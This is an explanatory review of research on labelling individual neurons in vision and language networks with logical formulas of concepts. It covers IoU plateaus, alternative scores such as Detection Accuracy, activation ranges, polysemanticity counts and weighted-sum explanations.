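This count is easy to misread because Mu and Andreas call each whole formula a "concept". The 100% at length ten means that no two neurons have exactly the same formula. A neuron's formula can still combine several concepts, and the same concept can appear in several neurons' formulas.

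With formulas of length one, the 512 vision neurons share about 196 labels. "Pool table" is the best label for 15 neurons, "house" for 12 and "corridor" for 11. By length three, nearly all of these groups have split up, and Mu and Andreas conclude that the neurons are much more specialised than Network Dissection's labels suggest.

Longer formulas would split up groups of neurons that share a formula, even if the neurons were nearly identical. There are more than 10³⁴ ways to write a formula of ten concepts, so a small difference between two neurons' masks is enough to change part of the formula. At length three, three neurons share the formula sink OR toilet OR bathtub and two others share sink OR toilet OR countertop. These count as two separate formulas, although all five neurons seem to respond to bathroom fittings or something similar. Measuring the overlap between the neurons' masks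 directly would better test how specialised they are.

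## Why the fit levels off

The average IoU of the image neurons that Mu and Andreas studied rises quickly over the first three concepts, slowly up to ten, and hardly at all after that. The curve had to level off somewhere, whatever the neurons respond to, because no score can exceed 1 and raising the maximum formula length can't lower the score, since the search can always keep a shorter formula. But those limits don't explain why the curve flattens at about 0.1 instead of close to 1, or why the gains become small at around ten concepts.

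### When one more concept improves the fit

La Rosa and Gilpin rewrite the IoU in a form that makes the effect of a new concept easy to see. Call a pixel a hit if the formula covers it and it lies inside the neuron's mask, and a false alarm if the formula covers it but it lies outside. The area covered by the mask or the formula is then the whole mask plus the false alarms:

IoU = hits ÷ (pixels in the neuron's mask + false alarms)

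Joining a concept to the formula by OR can add both hits and false alarms. New hits increase only the top of the fraction, because those pixels were already part of the mask. New false alarms increase only the bottom. The IoU therefore rises only if

new hits ÷ new false alarms > current IoU

Suppose a formula has 150 hits and the union is 1,500 pixels, so the IoU is 0.10. Adding a concept with 12 more hits and 100 more false alarms raises the IoU to 162 ÷ 1,600, or 0.101. If the concept adds only 8 hits with the same number of false alarms, the IoU falls to 158 ÷ 1,600, or 0.099.

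The same rule can be stated in terms of how often the neuron fires. At an IoU of 0.10, a concept qualifies if the neuron fires on more than one in eleven of the pixels the concept adds, or just over 9%. The neuron fires on only 0.5% of pixels across all images, so it has to fire about 18 times as often on the added pixels as it does on average. Only the added pixels count, so if the formula already includes "pitch", a label for volleyball courts is judged on the pixels that "pitch" leaves out.

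AND NOT removes pixels, so its rule is the mirror image. Excluding a concept raises the IoU only if

lost hits ÷ removed false alarms < current IoU

An exclusion that loses 8 hits and removes 100 false alarms raises the same 150 ÷ 1,500 (0.100) to 142 ÷ 1,400 (0.101). If it loses 12 hits for the same 100 false alarms, the result falls to 138 ÷ 1,400 (0.099). The 9% threshold therefore applies to cutting area as well as adding it. Adding an area improves the fit if the neuron fires in more than 9% of it, and cutting the area improves the fit if the neuron fires in less. AND follows the same rule because it cuts everything outside the second concept.

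As the fit improves, each added concept has to match the neuron more closely to improve it further. At an IoU of 0.059, the average with one concept, adding new area helps only if the neuron fires on more than 5.6% of it, which is 11 times the base rate. At 0.099, the average with up to ten concepts, the neuron has to fire on more than 9%. The search has also already used the concepts that help most, and the area they cover no longer counts as new.

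A small concept can also pass the bar but barely raise the IoU. For example, a concept that adds 3 hits and 10 false alarms to the formula above is far over the bar, because the neuron fires on 23% of its area. Adding it only raises the IoU from 0.100 to 0.101.

### What ten equal concepts would look like

These rules make the curve a poor tool for counting concepts. For example, a neuron might respond to ten labelled concepts and nothing else. If each concept covers 1,000 pixels, none of them overlap, and the neuron fires on 100 pixels of each, then all ten account for equal shares of its activity. Yet the first concept in the formula would bring the IoU to 0.053, while the tenth would add 0.001, because the first nine have already added 8,100 false alarms to the bottom of the fraction.

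The table compares this neuron with two other invented ones and with the average of the 35 real neurons from Mu and Andreas's list. The second neuron has twenty concepts of the same kind. The third fires on 110 pixels of each of four labelled concepts and on another 560 pixels that no label describes.

| Neuron | IoU, 1 concept | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal concepts | 0.053 | 0.081 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
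| Twenty equal concepts | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| Four equal concepts and unlabelled things | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Average of 35 real neurons | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.095 | |

The top row is very close to the real average, but this doesn't show that real neurons have ten equal concepts. The third row is also fairly close, and an average over 35 neurons hides large differences between them. The arithmetic also doesn't require the ten concepts to be separate ideas, so they could all be kinds of sports field.

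The second row shows that a neuron can encode more than ten concepts even when its fit levels off near ten. Half of that neuron's concepts come after the tenth, but together they add only 0.009 to the fit, so its curve shows diminishing returns after ten.

The height of the plateau is just as ambiguous. One way to see this is to convert the IoU to another common score, F1:

F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU)

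F1 is the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of two shares: how much of the neuron's mask the formula covers, and how much of the formula's area the neuron fires on. An IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.18, up from 0.11 for the average single concept. A formula can reach 0.18 by covering 10% of the mask with an area where the neuron fires on 90% of pixels, or by covering half the mask with an area where it fires on 11%. The formula for the ten-concept neuron above covers the entire mask but also scores 0.18, because the neuron fires on only a tenth of each concept.

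The neurons may have no further concepts, which would be the simplest explanation of the plateau. If so, the formulas already cover most of each mask but include too much else. They still wouldn't describe the neuron fully, because they couldn't specify which tenth of a sports field makes it fire. Mu and Andreas's averages can't show whether the formulas cover most of the mask or very little of it, because IoU combines the share of the mask that a formula covers with the share of the formula's area that lies inside the mask.

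### Missing labels

Another possible cause is that Broden lacks the right label, as it does for Mu and Andreas's neuron for vertical rails. Each label the search uses instead covers a lot that isn't a rail, such as the bedding in a cradle or the wheels of a bus. A label for rails could replace several concepts with one and would remove most of those false alarms. Without one, the formula is longer and its score levels off at a lower value.

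The label a neuron gets can depend on the images and labels in the probing dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Network Dissection twice to 123 neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the same kind of network that Mu and Andreas used. The first run used images from ADE20k and the second used images from Pascal, both of which are source collections for Broden. For 60 of the 123 neurons, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

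Ramaswamy and colleagues considered the possibility that a neuron responds to both pool tables and horses. They found that the concept from one dataset usually scores below 0.04 in the other, under Bau and colleagues' cut-off for a detector. This makes it less likely that the neuron strongly encodes a second concept, though a neuron could score low on horses in ADE20k just because horses are rare there. Dogs, similarly, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

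The scores changed as much as the labels did. Ramaswamy and colleagues list them for ten neurons, five of which kept a similar label. The best single concept for these neurons scores 0.079 on average with ADE20k and 0.186 with Pascal. One Pascal concept fits them nearly twice as well as ten ADE20k concepts fit the average neuron in Mu and Andreas's network. Some of the difference isn't due to better concepts. Neuron 386 is a bus neuron in both datasets, yet it scores 0.067 with ADE20k and 0.200 with Pascal. Bigger or more frequent buses in Pascal's photographs would be enough to cause that. The level at which the fit plateaus therefore depends at least partly on the photographs.

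Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in Broden are often harder to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. They trained linear classifiers on the features of a ResNet-18 to recognise the concepts, and these did much worse overall than the scene network did at recognising scenes. For example, the explanation for "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network that can recognise a bathroom without learning to recognise a bathtub may have no neuron that matches "bathtub" well. If so, no combination of such labels would fit well.

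### Labels that are too fine, and the language curve

Sometimes the vocabulary has labels only for the parts of an idea, as with the sports fields. The fit then levels off at a longer explanation, even though the neuron doesn't encode any more concepts.

This could be an important reason the scores in the language-inference network keep rising past 30 concepts. To describe a neuron that responds to people resting, the search has to list "sleeping", "sitting", "lying" and so on, and each word covers a few more sentence pairs. The NEIGHBORS operator helps only a little, because it adds five words at a time.

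The threshold for adding a concept is also much lower in that network, relative to how often the neurons are on. Neuron 870 has an IoU of 0.123, so a new word joined by OR improves the fit if the neuron is on for more than 11% of the sentence pairs that the word adds. Mu and Andreas kept only neurons that are on for at least 5% of all pairs, so 11% is at most 2.2 times this neuron's base rate, compared with 18 times for an image neuron on the plateau. If a neuron's IoU is no higher than its base rate, even an unrelated word joined by OR improves the fit.

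With more than 4,000 concepts to choose from, many will pass such a low threshold by a small margin, so we would expect a long, slow rise in fit even if the neurons followed simple rules. It is unclear whether this explains the whole difference between the two networks.

### What the search misses

The curve could also level off because beam search misses better formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm always finds the best formula, so it can test this possibility for short formulas.

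The algorithm starts by counting each concept's hits and false alarms, separating the pixels that carry only that label from those that carry several. For pixels with one label, OR adds the counts. Pixels with several labels may be shared between concepts, so if two concepts each have two such hits, joining them gives between two and four. From these limits, the algorithm works out the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. It extends the formula with the highest upper limit first, and throws out any formula whose upper limit is below the lower limit of another. Since the upper limit is never too low, the best formula can't be thrown out. On Broden, the search took an average of 1.6 hours per neuron in a ResNet-18, about as long as ordinary beam search.

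The table shows how much the fit improved for the neurons where beam search had missed the best formula.

| Network | Explanations that differ | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

A gain of 0.004 for 9% of neurons raises the mean IoU of the whole ResNet layer by about 0.0004. Going from one concept to ten raises it by 0.04, a hundred times as much. In some of the cases where the two formulas differ, including 17% of those in the ResNet, they have the same IoU and only connect the concepts differently.

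Individual neurons can gain more than this. For neuron 30 in the ResNet, beam search found a list of three places with an IoU of 0.088, while the best formula, (table AND dining room) OR interior balcony, has an IoU of 0.100. Neuron 56 shows why the search goes wrong. Its best formula is (table OR chair) AND dining room. To build it, the search must first keep "table OR chair", which covers tables and chairs in every kind of room and probably scores too low to stay in the beam. Adding "AND dining room" in the next step would have raised the score by excluding the other rooms.

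All these results are for formulas of at most three concepts and a beam of five. Mu and Andreas kept ten formulas at each step, so their search should, if anything, have missed fewer. La Rosa and Gilpin ran a faster version of beam search at lengths of 10 and 20, but they reported only the time it took (0.28 and 0.42 minutes per neuron), not the IoU. The gap at ten concepts is therefore unknown. It could be wider than at three, because beam search can't undo a bad early choice, which affects more steps when the formula is longer.

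Both methods build a formula by adding one concept at a time to the whole formula, so even the guaranteed best formula is only the best of those that can be built this way. Neither method can join two separate pairs, as in (table AND dining room) OR (bed AND hotel room). Describing a neuron that responds to particular objects in particular places would require such a formula. La Rosa and Gilpin think that capturing these neurons would probably take both longer formulas and a looser rule for building them.

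### Noise, cut-offs and chance

Noisy activations would also lower the plateau. If a neuron sometimes fires on a blank wall for no consistent reason, those pixels belong to its mask, but no formula can cover them without also covering many more pixels where the neuron doesn't fire.

The way researchers draw the mask has a similar effect. A neuron may be fairly active over an entire lake, but only the top 0.5% of its activations count as on, so most of the lake counts as a false positive for "water". Enlarging a coarse grid of activations to the size of the photograph also blurs the edges of the mask, which makes thin objects like rails harder to match.

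*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* provides some evidence that reducing activations to on or off loses useful information. It tested neurons whose correct concept is known, such as those in a network's output layer, and compared how well different scores rank correct neuron-concept pairs above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, correlation with the full activations reached 0.88 and IoU reached 0.81. The paper suggests that the cut-off is the likely reason for IoU's lower result, and that it is hard to find one cut-off that suits every neuron. So some of the misfit probably comes from the mask rather than the neuron, though we can't tell from a difference of 0.07 on this test how far the plateau would move without the cut-off.

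Chance, by contrast, makes the curve rise when it should be flat, because the search chooses from about 33,000 new formulas at each step and will keep some that fit these particular images by luck. The real plateau may therefore start earlier than the published curve suggests.

Rare labels are the most likely to cause this. ADE20k has 468 scene labels for about 22,000 images, an average of 47 images per label, and a few of its concepts have fewer than five examples. A scene label that applies to only five images passes the 9% threshold if the neuron happens to fire on nearly half of one of them.

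*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends judging an explanation on inputs that weren't used to generate it. Mu and Andreas's curves plot the score that their search maximised, so they can't show how much of the fit is due to chance. On new images, the average score might peak and then fall slightly as explanations get longer, as it does for some concepts when Fong and Vedaldi add neurons to a detector. Such a peak would be a better reason to stop at a certain length than a curve that only becomes less steep. Labelling neurons in networks with untrained weights would be another check.

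### Whether IoU is the right score

In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) object to the score itself. Mu and Andreas search for the formulas that maximise IoU and then judge them by IoU, so longer formulas score higher by design. In a ResNet-18, formulas of up to three concepts had a higher IoU than the single label for 99.8% of the 512 neurons.

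They propose a different score, Detection Accuracy, which is computed over images:

Detection Accuracy = images where the neuron fires on part of the formula's area ÷ images that contain the formula's area

Detection Accuracy measures how consistently the neuron responds when the described concept is present, regardless of how much of the concept the neuron's mask covers. The single label scored better for 56% of the ResNet-18 neurons and the longer formula for 43%. In AlexNet, the longer formula won more often, by 61% to 38%. As Makinwa and colleagues raised the limit on formula length to ten concepts in the ResNet-18, the average IoU rose while the average Detection Accuracy generally fell.

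Makinwa and colleagues also tried a search that still ranked formulas by IoU but stopped as soon as an extra concept failed to improve the neuron's Detection Accuracy. With this rule, 245 of the 512 neurons kept a single concept, whereas formulas for this kind of network usually have ten when IoU alone is used. After inspecting the 245 by hand, they judged that for 179 the single label expressed the same visual idea as the longer formula.

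However, Detection Accuracy is biased toward shorter formulas. Suppose 100 images contain a bed, 100 contain a sofa, and none contain both. If a neuron fires on the bed in 60 images and on the sofa in 30, "bed" scores 60% and "bed OR sofa" scores 45%, even though the longer formula describes the neuron more completely. When two concepts never share an image, joining them by OR averages their scores, so the result can't beat the better of the two. Detection Accuracy therefore falls with length almost as automatically as IoU rises.

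*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* offers a way to compare such biases, illustrated by a neuron that fires on pets and is tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision, the share of a concept's pictures on which the neuron fires, is perfect for "pet", but also for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that contain the concept. It is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", which is too broad. IoU is perfect only for "pet".

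The paper turns this example into two sanity checks. In the first, the researchers remove half of the correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the second, they add random labels until the concept is about twice as large, which makes it too broad. A good score should drop both times. The researchers required a drop for more than 90% of neurons, and only five of 18 scores passed without reservations. IoU was one of them, dropping for 94% of neurons in the first check and 99.8% in the second. F1 also passed, because it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. Precision dropped for only 46% of neurons in the first check.

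Detection Accuracy is close to precision, since it also measures how often the neuron fires when the concept is present and ignores where else it fires. This is a serious weakness for counting concepts. If a neuron responds to beds and igloos, "bed" can score well alone, so the score will never reveal the igloos. IoU penalises the omission, so it is better for finding additional meanings. But the sanity checks halve or double a concept, which is a much bigger change than adding a tenth concept to nine others, so they don't show that IoU is sensitive enough to determine whether the tenth one belongs.

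The best argument for Detection Accuracy is that it correlates more strongly than IoU with how often the network classifies images correctly. Makinwa and colleagues looked at the images where a neuron is active and its description applies, and measured the network's accuracy on them. Across neurons with a single label, this accuracy correlated at 0.58 with Detection Accuracy and 0.04 with IoU. For three-concept formulas, the figures were 0.49 and 0.12. They conclude that the extra concepts in long formulas matter less to the network's predictions than the first few. That is plausible, but a correlation across neurons can't show it for any particular concept, and the igloo test suggests that a neuron's less obvious meanings can matter too.

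### How many concepts people can use

Neither score penalizes length, although a formula is useful as an explanation only if someone can follow it. La Rosa and Gilpin note that researchers usually set the maximum length between three and ten, and that long formulas would help a reader little.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people cope with longer explanations by showing 125 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants explanations with different numbers of concepts. Participants recognised an average of 72% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8, and 57% when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts. Even short explanations helped little in predicting the network's answer. With 8 concepts, participants were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 60% for those who saw example images instead, and individual results varied widely in both cases.

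These were weighted lists of concepts explaining a network's predictions. One explanation of "bedroom" adds 4.2 points for a bed, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table, and continues through 37 concepts. A neuron's formula has no weights, but it can have exclusions nested inside other conditions, so it may be harder to follow than a list of the same length.

La Rosa and Gilpin give an example that is easy to misread with only three concepts, (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so the exclusion affects only the flowers. A reader could conclude without evidence that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, when nobody has checked how it responds to them. A ten-concept formula can contain several exclusions like this. Some language-inference formulas still gain fit past 30 concepts, but that is already about as many as most participants in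 Ramaswamy and colleagues' study would accept, even in a simple list.

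## Counts from the full range of activations in vision models

Mu and Andreas fitted their formulas for image neurons to only the strongest 0.5% of each neuron's activations and treated everything weaker as off. But later layers of the network receive the activation as a number, so a moderate activation still passes on a moderate signal. A neuron could respond strongly to pool tables and half as strongly to bookcases, and its formula might leave out the bookcases.

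### How much the weaker activations matter

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They removed neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one at a time, by setting each neuron's activation to zero. For each validation image, they recorded how much the removal changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of error that also accounts for the network's confidence. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activate the neuron most.

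| Images included, strongest first | Share of a neuron's effect, all layers | Share of a neuron's effect, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

An image in the top 0.2% matters about eight times as much as an average image, but there are so few of these images that explaining them perfectly would account for only 1.5% of the neuron's effect on the output.

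This comparison is a bit unfair to Mu and Andreas. Oikarinen and Weng rank whole images by their average activation, whereas the 0.5% rule selects single positions within images. On a 7 by 7 grid, the top 0.5% of activations could come from up to a quarter of the images. The rule therefore probably captures more of the effect than the first row suggests, though the table can't show how much more.

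### Five formulas for each neuron

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, kept Mu and Andreas's formulas but fitted them to the whole range of activations. The network, layer and labels were also the same. For each neuron:

1. Collect all its activations that aren't zero, over the whole probing dataset.
2. Split them into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups numbers lying close together.
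3. Turn each range into its own activation mask.
4. Search for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU for each mask.

Each neuron gets five formulas, with up to 15 concepts in total. To reduce computation, the researchers first use the sizes and outlines of the labelled areas to estimate the highest IoU each formula could reach, then compute the true IoU only for promising formulas. In a test on the usual top 0.5% of activations, this cut the exact calculations from about 40,000 per neuron to 129, and the time from more than an hour to under two minutes.

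Five ranges is a practical choice, because the scores fell slightly with more ranges and fewer than about 30% of the labels were new.

The table gives the averages for each range, with three-concept formulas for the usual top 0.5% in the last row. The last column refers to default labels, which are formulas that the search also produces for an untrained network.

| Activations | IoU | Share of the mask that the formula covers | Share of the formula's area inside the mask | Neurons with a default label |
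|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Top 0.5% | 0.08 | 15% | 18% | |

In the last row, about 85% of the mask lies outside the formula at length three. This helps with a question that Mu and Andreas's averages left open, which is whether their formulas cover most of a neuron's mask or very little of it. A formula of this length would cover 30% of the mask for the invented neuron with ten equal concepts, and 15% for the one with twenty. The low coverage counts against the idea that the first few concepts account for most of what these neurons respond to. It isn't evidence that real neurons encode twenty concepts, since noise and missing labels also leave parts of the mask uncovered.

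### Default labels

The lowest range has by far the highest IoU and the least informative formulas. Most are lists of colours, such as black OR blue OR grey, or colours mixed with something very common, like the sky, and the same few lists recur across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, whose weights are random, they found formulas of this kind in every range. They call a range with such a formula unspecialised.

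Random activations lead to colours because their IoU with a concept rises with the area the concept covers. Suppose a neuron is on at random for a third of all pixels. A formula that covers 10% of the pixels then has an IoU of 0.08, one that covers half has 0.25, and one that covers everything has 0.33. Since only size separates one concept from another, the search picks the labels that cover the most area, which in photographs are common colours. An IoU of 0.09 may therefore be informative when the mask is tiny, even though 0.27 means nothing by itself when the mask is large.

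Default labels seem to be associated with activations near zero. In a DenseNet-161, the neurons studied can also have negative activations, so values near zero fall into the middle range. That range had a default label for 95% of neurons, while the lowest and highest ranges each had one for 5%.

In the top activation ranges, the formulas for trained networks don't seem to come only from a search that always finds something. If they did, untrained networks should produce similar formulas, but they produce colours instead. The comparison covers only the labels, not the scores, so it can't show how much of the rise in Mu and Andreas's curve is due to chance.

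A network can still use a range of activations that is unspecialised. La Rosa and colleagues removed the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction. Removing the lowest of the five ranges changed 9.7% of predictions, and removing any one of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, about as many as removing a wider range, which suggests that a single strong activation matters much more than a single weak one. Both results fit Oikarinen and Weng's measurements.

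### Why 31% became 85%

Above the lowest ranges, many neurons follow a pattern that La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation. Weaker activations match general things such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones match particular objects. Neuron 455 responds to streets throughout, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. Neuron 368 has no common theme and matches windmills, closets or amusement parks, depending on the range.

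La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels in all its activation ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this standard, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among strong activations. La Rosa and colleagues call the evaluation subjective and say the numbers are only indicative.

Some increase was inevitable, because each added range is another chance to find an unrelated concept. If each of five ranges had an independent 31% chance of containing one, 84% of neurons would have at least one. Real ranges of the same neuron aren't independent, and the two studies use formulas of different lengths, so the close match to 85% is partly luck. Still, the jump from 31% to 85% doesn't necessarily mean that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones.

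How the inspectors treated default labels also affects the figure. Only 7% of the neurons had a non-default label in the lowest range, yet the inspectors judged 15% to have related labels across all ranges. For some neurons, they must have either ignored the default colour labels or accepted them as related to the other labels. Counting default labels as unrelated would have raised the polysemantic share above 90%.

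Some of the additional concepts may not be separate responses. La Rosa and colleagues note that weaker activations often surround the object that the strong ones pick out. Enlarging a coarse activation grid to the size of a photograph produces this pattern automatically, because interpolation surrounds every peak with a ring of intermediate values. If a neuron fires on a windmill, the ring falls on the sky and fields around it, and the search then looks for a formula that describes sky and fields. An inspector may or may not count those as related to windmills.

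### Labels without a fixed list

All these formulas still depend on what people have labelled. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human labels with the output of a segmentation model that can mark any concept a user types in. The user can group concepts by level of detail, such as whole objects, parts and colours, and add or remove concepts after seeing the resulting formulas.

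The test compared the model's labels with human ones on the same kind of network, again with five ranges and formulas of up to three concepts. For the highest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human ones. For the lowest range, it was 0.212 and 0.219, respectively. The model therefore seems to be an adequate substitute for human annotators.

This test compares two ways of drawing outlines, not two vocabularies, because it used the same list of concept names for both. Because of the maximum of three, the formulas also can't be used to count a neuron's concepts. But a researcher could use the method to find out how much of the plateau is due to missing labels, by adding "vertical rails" or "sports field" to the list and rerunning the search on the neurons that Mu and Andreas described that way.

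### Weighted sums of concepts

Splitting activations into five ranges still turns a number into a set of on-off masks. Oikarinen and Weng avoid masks altogether by predicting the activation itself, as a weighted sum:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that the image contains the concept, and each w is a weight learned for that neuron. One explanation can then include both strong and weak responses, with different weights. Oikarinen and Weng also object that 15 concepts joined by logical operators are hard to understand, and they aim for about five.

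The probabilities come from either human labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. A first regression gives most concepts a weight of zero. The method then builds a short list one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and adds the one that most improves the correlation between predicted and real activations. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no concept improves the correlation by at least 0.02. The method uses one part of the images to fit the weights, another to decide when to stop, and a third to compute the final score, so a chance fit to particular images can't inflate the score the way it can inflate an IoU.

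Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that look only at the top images find only the snow theme. The two groups may be more related than they look, since sleds and huskies often appear in the same photographs. Neuron 140 responds at different levels to different kinds of birds, which most people would call one concept.

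Explanations for neurons in the second-to-last layer had these average lengths and correlations:

| Network and training data | Concepts, human labels | Correlation | Concepts, SigLIP | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.37 | 0.29 | 4.68 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 4.70 | 0.34 | 4.25 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 7.60 | 0.43 | 6.08 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.97 | 0.32 | 1.82 | 0.35 |
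| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 1.53 | 0.19 | 1.51 | 0.22 |

The second row covers the same kind of network that Mu and Andreas studied, but its neurons get between four and five concepts instead of ten. The number is lower largely because of the stopping rule. Mu and Andreas's search keeps adding concepts for any gain in IoU, while this search requires a minimum gain. A smaller minimum would give longer explanations of the same neurons.

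Oikarinen and Weng don't publish a curve of fit against the number of concepts, so their results can't show where the fit would level off. Their closest comparison, on ResNet-50, fixed explanations at four or five concepts. Going from four to five raised the correlation from 0.355 to 0.377 with SigLIP and from 0.296 to 0.314 with human labels. The fit is therefore still rising at five concepts, but with diminishing returns, since the fifth added about 0.02 while the first four added an average of about 0.09 each with SigLIP and 0.07 with human labels.

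A neuron can also have a short explanation because it is hard to interpret. The last two rows of the table describe vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, and their neurons get fewer than two concepts on average. Oikarinen and Weng think that these neurons tend to be either very clear or very hard to interpret. A clear neuron needs only one concept, while for an uninterpretable one no further concept improves the explanation enough to be added. Both kinds get explanations of about the same length, so the correlation is needed to tell them apart.

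Even the best correlations leave most of the behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.44 explains only about a fifth of the variation in a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and Weng replaced the activations of neurons in ResNet-50 with SigLIP's predictions and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. The average score was 0.07, where 1 is perfect and always predicting the mean scores 0. SigLIP's results are also somewhat inflated, because they were evaluated using a related SigLIP model. When an older model was used instead, the correlation for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which was still the highest of the methods compared.

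A larger vocabulary improved the explanations only modestly. SigLIP explanations scored 0.338 with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, 0.377 with about 8,400 concepts, and 0.356 with 20,000 common English words. Missing words therefore can't be the whole reason that explanations fit badly, although a list of common words may lack names for things like vertical rails.

### Up to 128 texts for one neuron

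Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, describe neurons by what they contribute to the output rather than by what activates them. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which turn pictures and captions into points in a shared space, with matching pairs close together. A neuron in the image network has almost no direct influence on the final point, and removing it reveals little because other neurons compensate. The researchers therefore traced each neuron's influence on the output through the later attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image.

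This influence is large for fewer than 2% of images and nearly always shifts the output along the same line in the shared space. Texts are also points in that space, so a weighted sum of text directions can approximate the neuron's direction. Gandelsman and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 texts per neuron, chosen from common English words or from about 28,000 image descriptions. For each number of texts, they replaced the contributions of all neurons in one layer with these approximations and measured how well CLIP still classified ImageNet photographs.

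Accuracy approached its original level with 128 texts, the largest number they tried. They don't report a smaller number at which the gains stop, so there is no plateau to compare with Mu and Andreas's ten. Whole descriptions worked better than single words in short lists, but the difference disappeared in longer ones.

The shared space has 512 dimensions, so a weighted sum of 512 suitable texts can reproduce any direction in it exactly, including a random one. The curve therefore has to reach the original accuracy eventually, whatever the neurons encode, and the result does not show that each neuron has 128 meanings. Repeating the test with random directions would show how many fewer texts real neurons need. Some texts also have negative weights, so they describe what the neuron's direction points away from, like the exclusions in a logical formula.

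The texts with the largest weights are a better guide to meaning. For neuron 2914, they include descriptions of a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff, as well as the single words "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". The vehicles form one group, but the suit and the dog are harder to place, though they may be linked by folds and stripes.

Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether such combinations affect CLIP's answers, on a larger scale than Mu and Andreas's igloo test. For a pair of classes, they found words that important neurons link to the wrong class, had a language model write scenes containing those words and the right class, and generated pictures of the scenes. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer. For four other pairs of classes, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0, and when the words came from randomly chosen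 neurons, it was never above 1.3. Each test used 100 neurons together, so the results support the claim that unrelated meanings influence the output but don't show how many meanings any one neuron has.

### Testing clusters against chance

Another approach is to group similar images and count the groups. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) collect the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most and turn each into a point in CLIP's shared space. They then try grouping the points into two, three, four and five clusters, and keep the number that gives the most compact and best-separated clusters.

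Their polysemanticity index is the product of three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they follow the class labels of the images, and how clearly a single text fits each cluster. The researchers compare each score with a chance baseline from 20 randomised versions of the data and convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. A neuron at chance on all three has an index of 0.125.

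For the class-label baseline, the paper shuffles which patch belongs to which cluster, a simple and sound method. The baseline for separation is doubtful because it rotates all the points together, and a rotation leaves every distance between them unchanged, as Gupta and Kumar note. The rotated points should therefore form equally good clusters. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the separation score perfectly distinguishes real neurons from the baseline in the later of the two layers tested.

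With all three scores combined, a randomly chosen neuron in the last block of ResNet-50 has a higher index than a randomised one 98.7% of the time. In the block before it, the figure is 94.0%. These percentages are not the share of neurons that are polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar don't report that share or set a threshold for calling a neuron polysemantic. A higher index than the randomised baseline shows that a neuron's patches have some structure, but this could also be true of a neuron that responds to several breeds of dog.

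Most high-scoring neurons in the last block split best into two or three clusters. The method tries only two to five clusters, so it can never return one or more than five. It also uses only the top 50 patches, so it would miss a second meaning that appears at moderate activations, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The rankings aren't very stable either. Rankings from 40 and 50 patches correlate at only about 0.42, and changing the model that supplies the text matches leaves a correlation of 0.21 for that score.

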